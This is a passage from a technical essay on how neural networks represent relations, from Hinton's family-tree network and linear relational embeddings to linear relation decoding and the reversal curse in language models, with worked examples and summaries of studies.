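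| Unit A | Unit B | Accuracy | Odds | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.95 | 19 | 32.8% |
| on | off | 0.95 | 19 | 32.8% |
| off | on | 0.95 | 19 | 32.8% |
| off | off | 0.50 | 1 | 1.7% |

Ablating either unit alone changes nothing. Each is off in 34.5% of successes, so its individual importance is only 0.07. If the two were independent, both would be off in about 12% of successes, but the table gives 1.7%. This dependence shows that at least one of them has to be on.

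In the trained network, a unit's importance correlated with its activity at 0.66, but many highly active units had little importance. A Hinton diagram or a table of activities would have overstated their role. Knowing one unit's state reduced uncertainty about the network's current task by about 4%, while knowing a whole mask reduced it by about 83%, so the layer encoded the task as a pattern over many units. Dependencies of the kind in the table were rare, accounting for about 5% of the entropy.

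The computation took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor for a layer of 24 units. Nam and colleagues also trained another network to sample good masks, which needed about 1% of the computing and came close to the exact result, with small but measurable differences. They tested only one type of network on one dataset, and the method still sets units to 0, which has the drawbacks described above. Hinton's person layer would need very little computing, because six units have only 64 masks and the 104 queries would take 6,656 runs of the network.

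### Testing the claim "this unit encodes generation"

Hinton made this claim about one of the six person units in 1986, based on the drawing. A researcher with access to the network could test it.

1. **Check the pattern against chance.** The unit's activities should put the three generations in order without overlap. One family has four people in the oldest generation, six in the middle and two in the youngest, and there are 13,860 ways to assign twelve people to groups of those sizes. A unit with unrelated activities would produce the right order, in either direction, about once in 6,930 tries. This is a far stricter test than a probe that may combine many units. The same unit should fail it before training.

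2. **Separate generation from its doubles.** In these trees, Colin and Charlotte are the only people in the youngest generation and also the only unmarried ones. The oldest generation consists of exactly those people who have grandchildren. No analysis of these 24 people can tell "young" from "unmarried". The researcher would have to add someone such as an unmarried uncle, train the weights from his input unit on a few facts, and see which group his activity matches.

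3. **Change the unit and predict the error.** For (Penelope, has-husband, ?), the researcher would move the unit from its value for the oldest generation to its value for the middle one. The output should shift from Christopher towards Arthur, James and Charles, the English men of the middle generation. It should not shift towards women or Italians. A change of the same size to another unit should not produce this pattern.

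4. **Replace the unit with a handmade one.** Sharkey and colleagues list this among the ways to validate an explanation, and cite researchers who replaced the curve detectors in an image network with simple versions built by hand. Here the replacement would have one fixed activity for each generation and ignore everything else about the person. If the network still answers its queries, the smaller differences that the real unit makes within a generation are not essential.

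5. **Look for generation elsewhere.** Running all 64 masks would show whether other units can do the job when this one is off. A probe for generation on the other five units, tested on held-out people, would show whether they contain the information at all.

6. **Train the network again from other random weights.** If generation appears in every run but sometimes in one unit and sometimes across two, as it did in the reproduction with two opposite generation units, the evidence supports a claim about the layer. The unit in the drawing would then be one of several ways in which training can arrange the same feature.

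## Representing a relation as a matrix

Hinton's 1986 network combined its codes for a person and a relation in a layer of nonlinear units, whose individual roles he did not work out. From 2000 onwards, Paccanaro and Hinton replaced that layer with one matrix for each relation, so that completing a fact takes a single multiplication. Since 2023, researchers have looked for similar matrices in language models, which nobody designed to contain them.

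### A vector for each person, a matrix for each relation

In *Linear Relational Embedding*, each entity is a learned vector of $n$ numbers and each relation is a learned $n\times n$ matrix. To complete (Colin, has-mother, ?), the program multiplies Colin's vector by the matrix for has-mother and chooses the entity whose vector is nearest to the result. For a true triple $(a, R, b)$, training therefore aims at

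$$R\,a\approx b.$$

For a fixed relation, the step from person to answer is linear. Changing the relation changes the matrix, so the person and the relation combine by multiplication. The model can therefore learn facts that a network cannot learn if its output is the sum of a contribution from the person and one from the relation. It is also smaller than the 1986 network, which has 576 weights. With three-dimensional vectors, it needs 24 × 3 numbers for the people in the two families and 12 × 9 for the relations, 180 in all.

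### "Has-mother" worked by hand

Suppose a person's vector is $(g, s, 1)$. The generation $g$ is 1 for the oldest people, 0 for the middle generation and −1 for the youngest. The sex $s$ is 1 for men and −1 for women. The last coordinate is 1 for everyone. A mother is one generation older than her child and female, so the matrix has to turn $(g, s, 1)$ into $(g+1, -1, 1)$. For Colin, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&-1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

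a woman of the middle generation. The second column contains only zeros because a child's sex makes no difference to who the mother is.

The matrix needs the constant coordinate because it can only multiply a person's coordinates and add up the products, so it can't add one generation without a coordinate that is the same for everyone. Without the constant, Colin is $(-1, 1)$ and Charlotte is $(-1, -1)$, and the matrix must map both to their mother's coordinates, $(0, -1)$. That forces it to ignore sex and to map a generation of −1 to $(0, -1)$. It then maps James, whose generation is 0, to $(0, 0)$, but his mother is at $(1, -1)$.

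Multiplying two matrices composes their relations, with the right-hand matrix applied first. The matrix $F$ for has-father is the matrix $M$ for has-mother with the −1 changed to 1. The product $MF$ maps a person to their father's mother, a woman two generations up, and $FM$ maps them to their mother's father, a man two generations up.

The result for Colin describes Victoria, but it describes his aunts Margaret and Jennifer equally well. A fourth coordinate $b$, for the branch of the family, can separate them. It is 1 for Christopher, Penelope and their children, −1 for Andrew, Christine and their children, and 0 for Colin and Charlotte. Margaret and Charles, who married in, get 3 and −3. If the matrix for has-mother also turns $b$ into $b-g$, it gives all six English has-mother facts exactly. The values for Margaret and Charles look odd, but they allow has-husband to be linear too. Its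 matrix keeps $g$, sets $s$ to 1 and turns $b$ into $b+2g-2$, which gets all five English husbands right. A training procedure has to find numbers like these for every person and relation at once.

### Keeping the vectors from collapsing

The obvious procedure is to minimise the total squared error over the $C$ training triples,

$$S=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert R^c a^c-b^c\rVert^2.$$

If every vector and matrix is zero, $S$ is also zero, but the model is useless. Shrinking the vectors reduces $S$ whenever the fit is imperfect. For example, if all the vectors shrink to 90% of their length while the matrices stay the same, each difference $Ra-b$ also shrinks to 90%, and $S$ falls to 81% of its previous value. Paccanaro and Hinton found that minimising $S$ alone almost always made the vectors and matrices collapse to zero.

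To prevent this, they scored the right answer against all the other entities. They treated $Ra$ as a noisy copy of one of the entity vectors and computed the probability that it was a copy of the right one:

$$P(b\mid Ra)=\frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_{v}e^{-\lVert Ra-v\rVert^2}}.$$

The sum runs over all the entities. Training maximises the logarithm of this probability, added up over the triples. Collapse now scores badly, because 24 identical vectors give every answer a probability of 1/24, whose logarithm is −3.18. The best possible value for a single right answer is 0. Maximising the score pulls $Ra$ towards the right answer and away from nearby wrong ones.

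This objective rewards $b$ for being closer to $Ra$ than other entities are, whereas the triple states that $Ra$ should equal $b$. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore moved from one goal to the other during training, by maximising

$$G=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{k_c}\log\frac{e^{-\lVert R^ca^c-b^c\rVert^2}}{\left[\sum_v e^{-\lVert R^ca^c-v\rVert^2}\right]^{\alpha}}$$

while lowering $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 0. Here $k_c$ is the number of right answers to the query, so Colin's two aunts together count as much as his one mother. At $\alpha=1$ this is the probability score. At $\alpha=0$ the denominator disappears, and maximising $G$ means minimising the squared error. By then the vectors have spread out and most triples fit closely, so shrinking has little error left to remove. This *annealing* gave much better generalisation than the probability score alone. Training took a few hundred updates,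 and different starting points led to different vectors that almost always generalised equally well.

### Numbers on a spiral and families in a mirror

Paccanaro and Hinton first tried the method on arithmetic. The entities were 50 consecutive integers and the relations were the nine operations from −4 to +4. Of the 450 possible queries, 20 have answers outside the range, which leaves 430 triples. After training on 143 randomly chosen triples, the model completed all 430 correctly.

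Training arranged the numbers' two-dimensional vectors along a spiral, with smaller numbers nearer the centre. A matrix that rotates the plane by a fixed angle and stretches it by a fixed factor moves every number one step along such a spiral, so applying it three times adds 3. A 2 × 2 matrix has only four entries, so a few examples of "plus 3" are enough to determine the relation for every number. Each step only multiplies the vector, so the spiral also needs no constant coordinate.

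On the family trees, the model generally completed all 112 triples after training on 84, though Paccanaro and Hinton did not say how often it succeeded.

In another run, with all 112 triples in training and three-dimensional vectors, a plane separated the English from the Italians. Each person's vector was the mirror image of their counterpart's in the other family, and the third component nearly encoded nationality. A mirror arrangement can share knowledge efficiently between the families. If reflecting a vector and then applying a relation's matrix gives the same result as applying the matrix and then reflecting, every fact the matrix gets right for one family is also right for the other. The 1986 network also shared knowledge efficiently, since most of its person units responded alike to counterparts.

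### Two aunts, or no answer at all

Choosing the nearest vector gives one answer, but Colin has two aunts. The matrix for has-aunt maps his vector to a single point. In the hand-made coordinates, Margaret is at $(0, -1, 3, 1)$ and Jennifer at $(0, -1, -1, 1)$. The point with the smallest total squared distance to both is halfway between them, at $(0, -1, 1, 1)$. Victoria, Colin's mother, is at that point, so the model would return her as his aunt.

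Training therefore has to place the two aunts close together and Victoria farther away. But if $\alpha$ fell to 0 for such relations, the only perfect fit would give both aunts the same vector, making them indistinguishable as wives of different men. Paccanaro and Hinton stopped the annealing earlier in these cases.

Queries without an answer need a different remedy, because some vector is always nearest. After training the vectors and matrices, Paccanaro and Hinton fixed them and added a "don't know" option to compete with the entities. If $d_i$ is the distance from $Ra$ to entity $i$, the probabilities are in the proportions

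$$P(\text{entity } i)\propto e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma_R^2},\qquad P(\text{don't know})\propto e^{-r_R^2/2\sigma_R^2}.$$

Each relation has its own $\sigma_R$ and $r_R$. An entity at distance $r_R$ is exactly as likely as "don't know", so $r_R$ acts as a radius beyond which "don't know" is more likely than the entity. Two aunts at similar distances inside the radius share the probability.

The hand-made map for has-mother shows why this works. It sends Colin exactly to Victoria. It sends Margaret, whose parents are not in the tree, to a point 1 unit from the nearest person, who is Margaret herself. It sends Christopher to a point 1.4 units from the nearest person. With $r_R=0.7$ and $\sigma_R=0.3$, Victoria gets a probability of about 93% for Colin, and "don't know" gets 6%. "Don't know" gets about 94% for Margaret and more than 99.9% for Christopher.

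To learn the two numbers for each relation, Paccanaro and Hinton used one triple with an answer and one query without, for a total of 12 of each. They had already trained the vectors and matrices on 88 triples, and they kept another 12 for testing. The model answered all 12 test triples correctly, though it sometimes assigned part of the probability to "don't know". On queries without an answer, it almost always gave "don't know" a probability of 1. On the number problem, it handled all 450 queries correctly.

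### Adding a vector instead

A matrix has $n^2$ numbers per relation, which becomes expensive for the large collections of triples known as knowledge graphs. Translation models, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, use only a vector. The relation shifts the subject to the object:

$$v_s+w_r\approx v_o.$$

Representing a relation as a shift suits the number problem well, since "plus 3" can be a shift of three steps along a line, but it cannot express several of the family relations.

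- **Symmetric relations.** If Arthur's spouse is Margaret and Margaret's is Arthur, adding $w$ twice must lead back to the start. Then $2w=0$, so $w=0$ and husband and wife have the same vector.
- **Relations that give several people the same answer.** Arthur and Victoria have the same father, so $v_{\text{Arthur}}+w$ and $v_{\text{Victoria}}+w$ are equal, and brother and sister must have the same vector. The model then cannot tell Penelope's son from her daughter. A matrix avoids this by multiplying the sex coordinate by zero.
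- **Combinations in which order matters.** Shifts give the same result in either order, so Colin's mother's father would be the same person as his father's mother. In the tree they are Christopher and Christine.

In practice, translation models only have to fit approximately, so they can still score well on many facts. But Liu, Wu and Yang (2017), in *Analogical Inference for Multi-relational Embeddings*, cite earlier comparisons in which matrices did substantially better. They also match types of matrix to types of relation. A symmetric matrix gives $(s,r,o)$ and $(o,r,s)$ the same score, as "is identical to" requires, and rotations suit relations that pair entities one to one. To need only $n$ numbers per relation, their own model requires every pair of matrices to give the same product in either order, so it again confuses a mother's father with a father's mother.

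### Looking for the matrices in language models

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model completes facts by doing something close to multiplying by a matrix. For example, given "Miles Davis plays the", the model predicts "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activity in a middle layer at the last token of "Miles Davis", where a token is a word or a piece of one. Let $o$ be the activity in the final layer from which the model predicts the next token. Many nonlinear layers lie between $s$ and $o$, so the computation that links them could be nonlinear.

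Hernandez and colleagues did not train a matrix. They computed the derivative of each number in $o$ with respect to each number in $s$. This table of derivatives, the *Jacobian*, is the best linear description of how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. They averaged it over eight subjects for the same relation to get a matrix $W$, computed an average offset $b$ in the same way, and predicted

$$o\approx\beta W s+b.$$

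Adding $b$ has the same effect as the constant coordinate in the family example. The factor $\beta$ corrects for slopes that came out too small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the average match was 0.43 without this factor and 0.59 with $\beta=2.25$.

The main score, *faithfulness*, is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model choose the same first token. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, and scored only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model on a majority of subjects. Faithfulness was above 0.9 for superlatives such as "largest", between 0.84 and 0.87 for capital cities depending on the wording of the prompt, about 0.8 for an athlete's sport, and only 0.41 to 0.46 for occupations. A pure translation, $s+b$, did clearly worse.

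They also tested whether the model uses this structure. Running the formula backwards gives the change in $s$ that should switch the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". After that change, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Such edits worked in about 81% of cases on average, more often than the formula predicted the model's answers.

But for some relations, every method did poorly. For the chief executives of companies, none reached 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J could name dozens of them. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are the names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that these relations may have too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly.

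### Word forms and the limits of a perfect score

The case for using a matrix without an added vector is strongest for relations between forms of a word. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) applied the same method to GPT-J with and without the added vector $b$. On 14 such relations, including plurals, the matrix alone was 90% faithful and the full formula 95%, compared with 40% and 61% on other relations. Adding a vector without a matrix failed on word forms.

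Tests in several languages with another model, Llama-7B, showed a similar contrast. The matrix alone scored 56% and the full formula 68% on plurals, compared with 19% and 70% on the typical colours of things. This makes sense because a plural depends on the particular word, while a shared vector meaning "some colour" already rules out most of the vocabulary. Xia and Kalita did not test whether editing the representations changed the answers.

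In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (September 2026), Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara used a different test. They joined the vectors of two words into one long vector $e$ and looked for a matrix $M$ such that $Me$ is close to zero for related pairs and has a length of at least 1 for unrelated ones. Inflections and derived words had zero error in all three sets of embeddings, but this is weak evidence. Factual relations had errors of about 0.46, and relations of meaning, such as part and whole, had errors above 0.8.

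Random vectors would probably produce much the same pattern. In GloVe, one of the three sets, the joined vectors have 600 dimensions, and each relation between a word and a derived word has at most 202 related pairs. Many directions are therefore at right angles to every related pair, and a matrix that depends only on those directions gives exactly zero for all the related pairs. An unrelated pair will almost always have some component in those directions, whatever the vectors mean.

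The errors for the other relations can arise from the pairings themselves. Suppose the dataset pairs India with Hindi and English, and Britain with English. Because each long vector is just two word vectors side by side,

$$(\text{Britain},\text{Hindi})=(\text{Britain},\text{English})+(\text{India},\text{Hindi})-(\text{India},\text{English}).$$

A matrix that gives zero for the three true pairs must also give zero for the false one, whatever the word vectors are. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found that relations with many such overlaps were the hardest to fit, but they reported no test on held-out pairs or random vectors that would separate this effect from something the models had learned.

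### Capitals, fathers and familiarity

A linear map is more likely to represent a factual relation well if the facts appeared often in the model's training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in that text and repeated the editing test on 24 relations. The success of the edits correlated with these counts at 0.82. Linear maps formed consistently once the subject-object pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. This held regardless of how early in training the model reached that count, and some relations became linear at lower counts.

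The gap between relations persists in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (October 2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues found that the method of Hernandez and colleagues matched OLMo-3-7B on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

To explain the gap, they measured what the model associates with each subject in general. They applied the same kind of derivative to the prompt "X is known for" and recorded how highly the result ranked the answer to the real query. Although this prompt doesn't mention the relation, the score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. For example, country names strongly evoke their capitals, but few people are known for their father's name.

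In Hinton's family trees, a matrix can easily map a person to their father because generation, sex and branch determine who the father is. No such rule gives an actor's father, so a matrix can extract the father's name only if the actor's representation contains it.

The low score for fathers may also exaggerate how nonlinear the model is. Rohweder and colleagues scored everyone in the list, probably including many people whose fathers the model does not know, so the formula had to match the model's guesses as well as its knowledge. The score counts only the first token, which can distort results in either direction. When asked which university people attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the formula could match those answers without identifying any university. Some names lead the model to the wrong person. The actor Barry Sobel, for instance, evoked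 words that fit the rabbi Henry Sobel.

### What the matrix contains

Even a faithful matrix may not represent the relation it came from. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a character trait and a university degree were almost interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 in any combination. Maps that output a country also worked on one another's subjects. The researchers concluded that the maps mostly extract broad properties such as gender or country.

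They also replaced 47 separate matrices, with about 788 million parameters, with a shared model that had fewer than a million and did better than the matrices from derivatives. The shared model could produce a working matrix for an unseen relation only if its training set included a near-equivalent, except in arithmetic. After training on relations such as "plus 6", it produced matrices for unseen arithmetic relations that were right 96% of the time, which recalls the regular structure of the spiral.

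Rohweder and colleagues computed one formula for a country's capital and another for its largest city, using 22 countries where the two differ. The capital formula gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still got 12 right when they kept its added vector but replaced its matrix with the one from the largest-city formula. The added vector alone got none right. This suggests that, for this pair of relations, the matrix mainly carries information about the country, and the added vector determines whether the output is the capital or the largest city. The reverse swap worked less well, reducing the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

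As of late 2026, the evidence only partly supports the claim that language models represent relations as matrices. A matrix alone reproduces many word forms. Adding a vector makes it possible to reproduce many well-known facts, but the matrix in these cases often isn't specific to the relation. The method fails for names of parents and chief executives, and researchers disagree about how much of that failure is due to the model rather than the method.

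### When a trained map succeeds and a derivative fails

A derivative describes the model's computation near a few subjects, so it can miss a linear pattern that a map trained on many examples would find. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to reproduce the models' own probabilities for questions about a sentence, such as its tense or whether it is true. In Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, the probes matched the models' choices on tense and truth with scores above 0.9 (out of 1), while the derivative method came close only on truth. For identifying a sentence's language, the probe scored 0.98 on Llama-3.1 but 0.62 on Gemma-2, and translating the question into Spanish or Italian lowered Gemma-2's score by about 12 points. Linearity depends on the model and the wording as well as on the relation. These questions had between 2 and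 20 possible answers, so the results do not show whether the father relation is linear.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* covers relations with many more answers. For each relation in five language models, the study trained a separate map from the subject's representation to the output vector of the answer's first token, then tested it on subjects left out of training. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the maps ranked the correct token first 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was highest about three quarters of the way through each network. A trained map shows that the information is linearly available, but unlike the edits to Miles Davis, it doesn't show that the model extracts it linearly.

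### Linearity built in and linearity found

Paccanaro and Hinton's results show that the family relations can be represented as linear maps in a few dimensions, and that imposing those maps helps a model fill in missing facts. The second result is informative because a wrong constraint would have hurt performance. A translation model, for example, could not have distinguished Arthur from Victoria. The results cannot show that networks would represent relations as matrices without being made to, because Paccanaro and Hinton allowed nothing else.

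Finding a matrix in a language model is better evidence of what training produces, but the network's design affects the result there too. A language model chooses its next token by taking the dot product of its final activity with one vector per token, so the answer has to be linearly readable by the last layer. Hernandez and colleagues found that for many relations the answer is already linearly readable halfway through the network, at the subject's name, and that one map per relation can read it for subjects the map was not fitted to.

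The cleanest test is a small network that could solve its task without representing relations linearly, such as the one-layer transformer in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. It memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects, so no family structure could favour a linear solution. A linear readout with a separate map for each relation was almost perfect on held-out subjects, but only when training could change the embeddings. The maps could not have succeeded through flexibility alone, because subjects far outnumbered dimensions.

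With frozen random embeddings, the same network still memorised the facts, but for 16 relations it needed at least 512 dimensions instead of 128. The network therefore did not need a linear code to memorise the facts, but gradient descent produced one when the embeddings were trainable.

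## One entity in two roles: whether a network knows it is the same

Paccanaro and Hinton's model represents a person with the same vector in a query and as an answer. Hinton's 1986 network had separate weights for the two roles, with one set leading out of Colin's input unit and another leading into his output unit. Hinton discussed the problem this raises in the same paper, using sentences about John and Mary.

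### Why John gets two codes

A network can store "John hit Mary" by using separate groups of units for the agent, the relation and the patient (the person acted on). The agent group holds a pattern for John, and the patient group holds a pattern for Mary. Each unit stands for a feature of whatever fills its group's role, so one unit might be active only when the agent is male. In such a *role-specific representation*, John has different patterns in "John hit Mary" and "Mary divorced John".

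Hinton saw two apparent flaws in using different patterns for the same person in different roles. It seems wasteful, and it is unclear how anyone could tell that the John who hit Mary has anything to do with the John she divorced. A conventional program avoids both problems by using the same symbol for John in every role.

Hinton defended the extra patterns as useful for retrieval. Someone trying to recall what John did wants only the propositions in which John is the agent. Separate cues for "John" and "agent" would also match "Mary divorced John", which contains both. The network therefore needs a code for the combination, even if it also has one for John alone. Similarly, a reader filling the gap in "c-ip" needs words with those letters in those places, and a search for any word containing c, i and p would also find "epic".

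To preserve identity, Hinton proposed a single *canonical* code for each concept and a mechanism that translates between it and the role-specific codes. He had shown in 1981 how a network could translate between such codes, but the family-tree network had no such mechanism.

Without it, the network may learn no useful input code for some people, because backpropagation does not correct the weights out of an inactive input unit. Suppose Victoria has a third child, Emma, who appears in training only as an answer, as in (Victoria, has-daughter, Emma). The network can learn to produce Emma's name, but her input weights stay random, apart from any weight decay, so her code in (Emma, has-mother, ?) is meaningless. The four queries held out in 1986 could hardly have exposed this, because each person is the subject of at least three of the 104 queries.

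### The reversal curse

Large language models often fail in a similar way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented facts stated in one order, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The models could not produce the name when given the description. Adding paraphrases, or other facts stated in both orders, did not help. They also asked GPT-4 pairs of questions about 1,000 celebrities and their parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", and found tentative evidence of the same problem.

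The *reversal curse* is usually summarised as learning "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this wording can mislead, because swapping two names does not always give a true statement. The reverse of $(A,R,B)$ is $(B,R^{-1},A)$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. If Colin's mother is Victoria, a fair reversed query asks for Victoria's son, not her mother.

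### One embedding per concept

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether transformers can learn reversal when each entity and relation has its own embedding instead of a name. The experiment used six pairs of inverse relations and two separate sets of entities. For the larger set, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so the network could learn which relations were inverses. For the smaller set, it contained only one direction of each fact, and the network was tested on the other.

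Transformers with between 1 and 18 layers scored 0.81 to 0.975 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun reported the best result on the test facts from any point in training. Still, ordinary transformers that predicted only the last term of each fact clearly learned to reverse facts.

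Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, whatever their depth. Using the same token embeddings for input and output did not help, presumably because each embedding stood for part of a name and not for a whole entity.

Their explanation draws on the *binding problem* of how a brain or network combines scattered information into unified percepts and knowledge. A transformer's lower layers combine the tokens of a name into a code for the person, and its upper layers form a code for the name the network is about to produce. Wang and Sun conjecture that training does not make these two codes match, so what the network learns about Mary Stone as an answer is not available when she is the subject. Hinton described the same loss of identity, but between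 groups of units rather than layers.

A test of the idea used a network with two modules. The first turns every name into a code, and the second predicts the code of the answer. The first module also supplies the target for the second, so each person has the same code in both roles. This design, a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, works much like Hinton's canonical code. With one layer in each module, it scored 0.86 on reversed facts.

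The score fell to 0.23 with 3 layers in the name module and 18 in the predictor. Wang and Sun attribute the decline to *entanglement*, in which learning about one person disturbs the code of another. Suppose the last layer of the name module computes codes $a$ and $b$ from hidden activities $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both people occur in a training step of size $\eta$, the change in $a$ is

$$\Delta a=-\eta\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b},$$

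where $L$ is the error. If each name activates ten units at strength 1 and the names have five in common, half of $b$'s correction is added to $a$'s. The same overlap lets a fact about chimpanzees carry over to gorillas, but two people with similar names need not have anything else in common.

When 20 entities instead of 10 shared each token, deeper versions scored close to zero. Widening the layers helped a little, but adding a *memory layer*, which activates only a few of a very large set of units and in effect gives each name its own embedding, helped much more. But adding a memory layer to a standard transformer did not produce reversal, so mismatched codes seem to be the main obstacle and entanglement a further one.

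The experiment is fairly strong evidence that a shared code makes reversal possible. It is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in ordinary transformers, because the redesign also changed what the network was trained to predict. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to know in advance where the codes for entities would form. Their memory layer also treats each name as a different entity, so it would hinder learning about people with two names.

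### Word order and separate entries

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, attribute these failures to word order instead. They trained transformers from scratch on text about invented people. For some families, the text included "A is the father of B" but not "B is the son of A". The best models still answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time, although the training text never described B as a son. They answered "Who is the father of B?" correctly only about 50% of the time, although the text included the answer directly. The models had learned what the inverse relation means, but they had trouble retrieving A from B.

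For people's jobs, the training text used both orders, and the gap between forward and reversed questions almost disappeared. A diffusion language model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of working from left to right, also showed almost no gap. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which such models still failed at reversal, and fragmented entity representations are among the suggested causes.

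Word order can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun's transformers also predicted from left to right, yet learned reversal when each concept had its own embedding. The two accounts are compatible. Left-to-right training determines which queries a model has practised, and a mismatch between an entity's codes in its two roles would explain why practice in one direction does not help in the other.

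Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined networks trained to restore hidden words. If the network can see the words on both sides of the gap, a fact such as "A > B" can also train it to produce A from B. On invented celebrities, one such model answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly, and another, trained with a different form of this method, answered 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when training never hid A. In another test, training never hid B, and the model could not produce B even when asked in the forward direction. Seeing a name many times does not teach a network to output it, just as an active input unit in Hinton's network does not train the corresponding output unit.

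Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the codes for a fact and its reverse in the successful networks. The codes were far apart, and they found no distinctive offset between them with a linear probe, so they concluded that the networks probably store two separate entries. This is weaker evidence than the 0% scores, because they measured the codes where the network was about to output B in one case and A in the other, and those codes would have to differ even if both came from a single stored fact. Still, a network can apparently answer in both directions without a unified code for the fact.

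### Stating that Alice is Alice

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the two roles by changing the training data. They added statements that map a person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer transformer trained with these statements can answer reversed queries, whereas one trained only on the forward facts cannot.

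A simplified case with one couple shows why. Let the columns of a weight matrix stand for the person in the query and the rows for the answer, with Alice first and Bob second. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a weight of, say, 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. The weight $x$ that leads from Bob to Alice is free. Without and with the identity statements, the matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

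In this type of network, gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values. For the first matrix that sum is $1+|x|$, which is smallest at $x=0$, so the network learns nothing about the reverse. For the second it is $\sqrt{3+x^2+2|1-x|}$, which falls from 2.24 at $x=0$ to a minimum of 2 at $x=1$. The network learns the reverse fact because doing so makes the weights simpler. The full proof also includes the relations and assumes that the vector for "wife" is exactly the opposite of the vector for "husband".

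Ma and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with 100 randomly matched couples. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50%. The plain statement about Alice's name did not work here, so they rephrased it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. This pattern fits Wang and Sun's finding that reversal becomes hard when a network has to assemble an entity from parts of its name.

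### Reversing a relation by transposing its matrix

Both directions can also follow from one stored relation if the network scores facts in a suitable way. In a *bilinear* model, each relation has a matrix $M$, and the score for the fact that links $a$ to $b$ is $a^\top M b$. The score is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing:

$$a^\top M b=(a^\top M b)^\top=b^\top M^\top a.$$

The transposed matrix therefore gives the reversed fact the same score. For example, let Arthur be $(1,0)$, Margaret $(0,1)$ and has-wife

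$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The triple (Arthur, has-wife, Margaret) scores 1, and (Margaret, has-wife, Arthur) scores 0. With $M^\top$, the ordered pair (Margaret, Arthur) scores 1, so $M^\top$ serves as has-husband.

This works only if each person has the same vector in both roles. If Arthur and Margaret had separate vectors $a'$ and $b'$ as answers, training on has-wife would set $a^\top M b'$, but the reversed fact would depend on $b^\top M^\top a'$, a different number.

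Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, looked for this structure in transformers with about 206 million parameters. The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people, with eight relations and 36 facts per family. For half the families, they left out each family's 12 father and mother facts and used them as the test. The network could work these out from facts about sons, daughters, husbands and wives.

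Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, combining nine strengths of weight decay with three sets of random starting weights. Every model learned all its training facts. Models with weight decay below 1 did badly on the missing parents. Some with stronger weight decay also did badly, but others answered almost perfectly. The researchers compared a successful model (over 98% accuracy) with a failed one (below 40%). Each family has only three fathers and three mothers, so guessing among the right three people would give 33%.

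This version of the task is easier than the one with invented celebrities because each person appears in both roles in the training data. Everyone in a family also has the same middle name and surname, so the network only has to find the right first name.

### Three probes of the family transformers

Kim and colleagues tried to reconstruct each relation from the codes for the two people, using three kinds of probe:

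| Probe | Test of the relation | Accuracy in the successful model |
|---|---|---|
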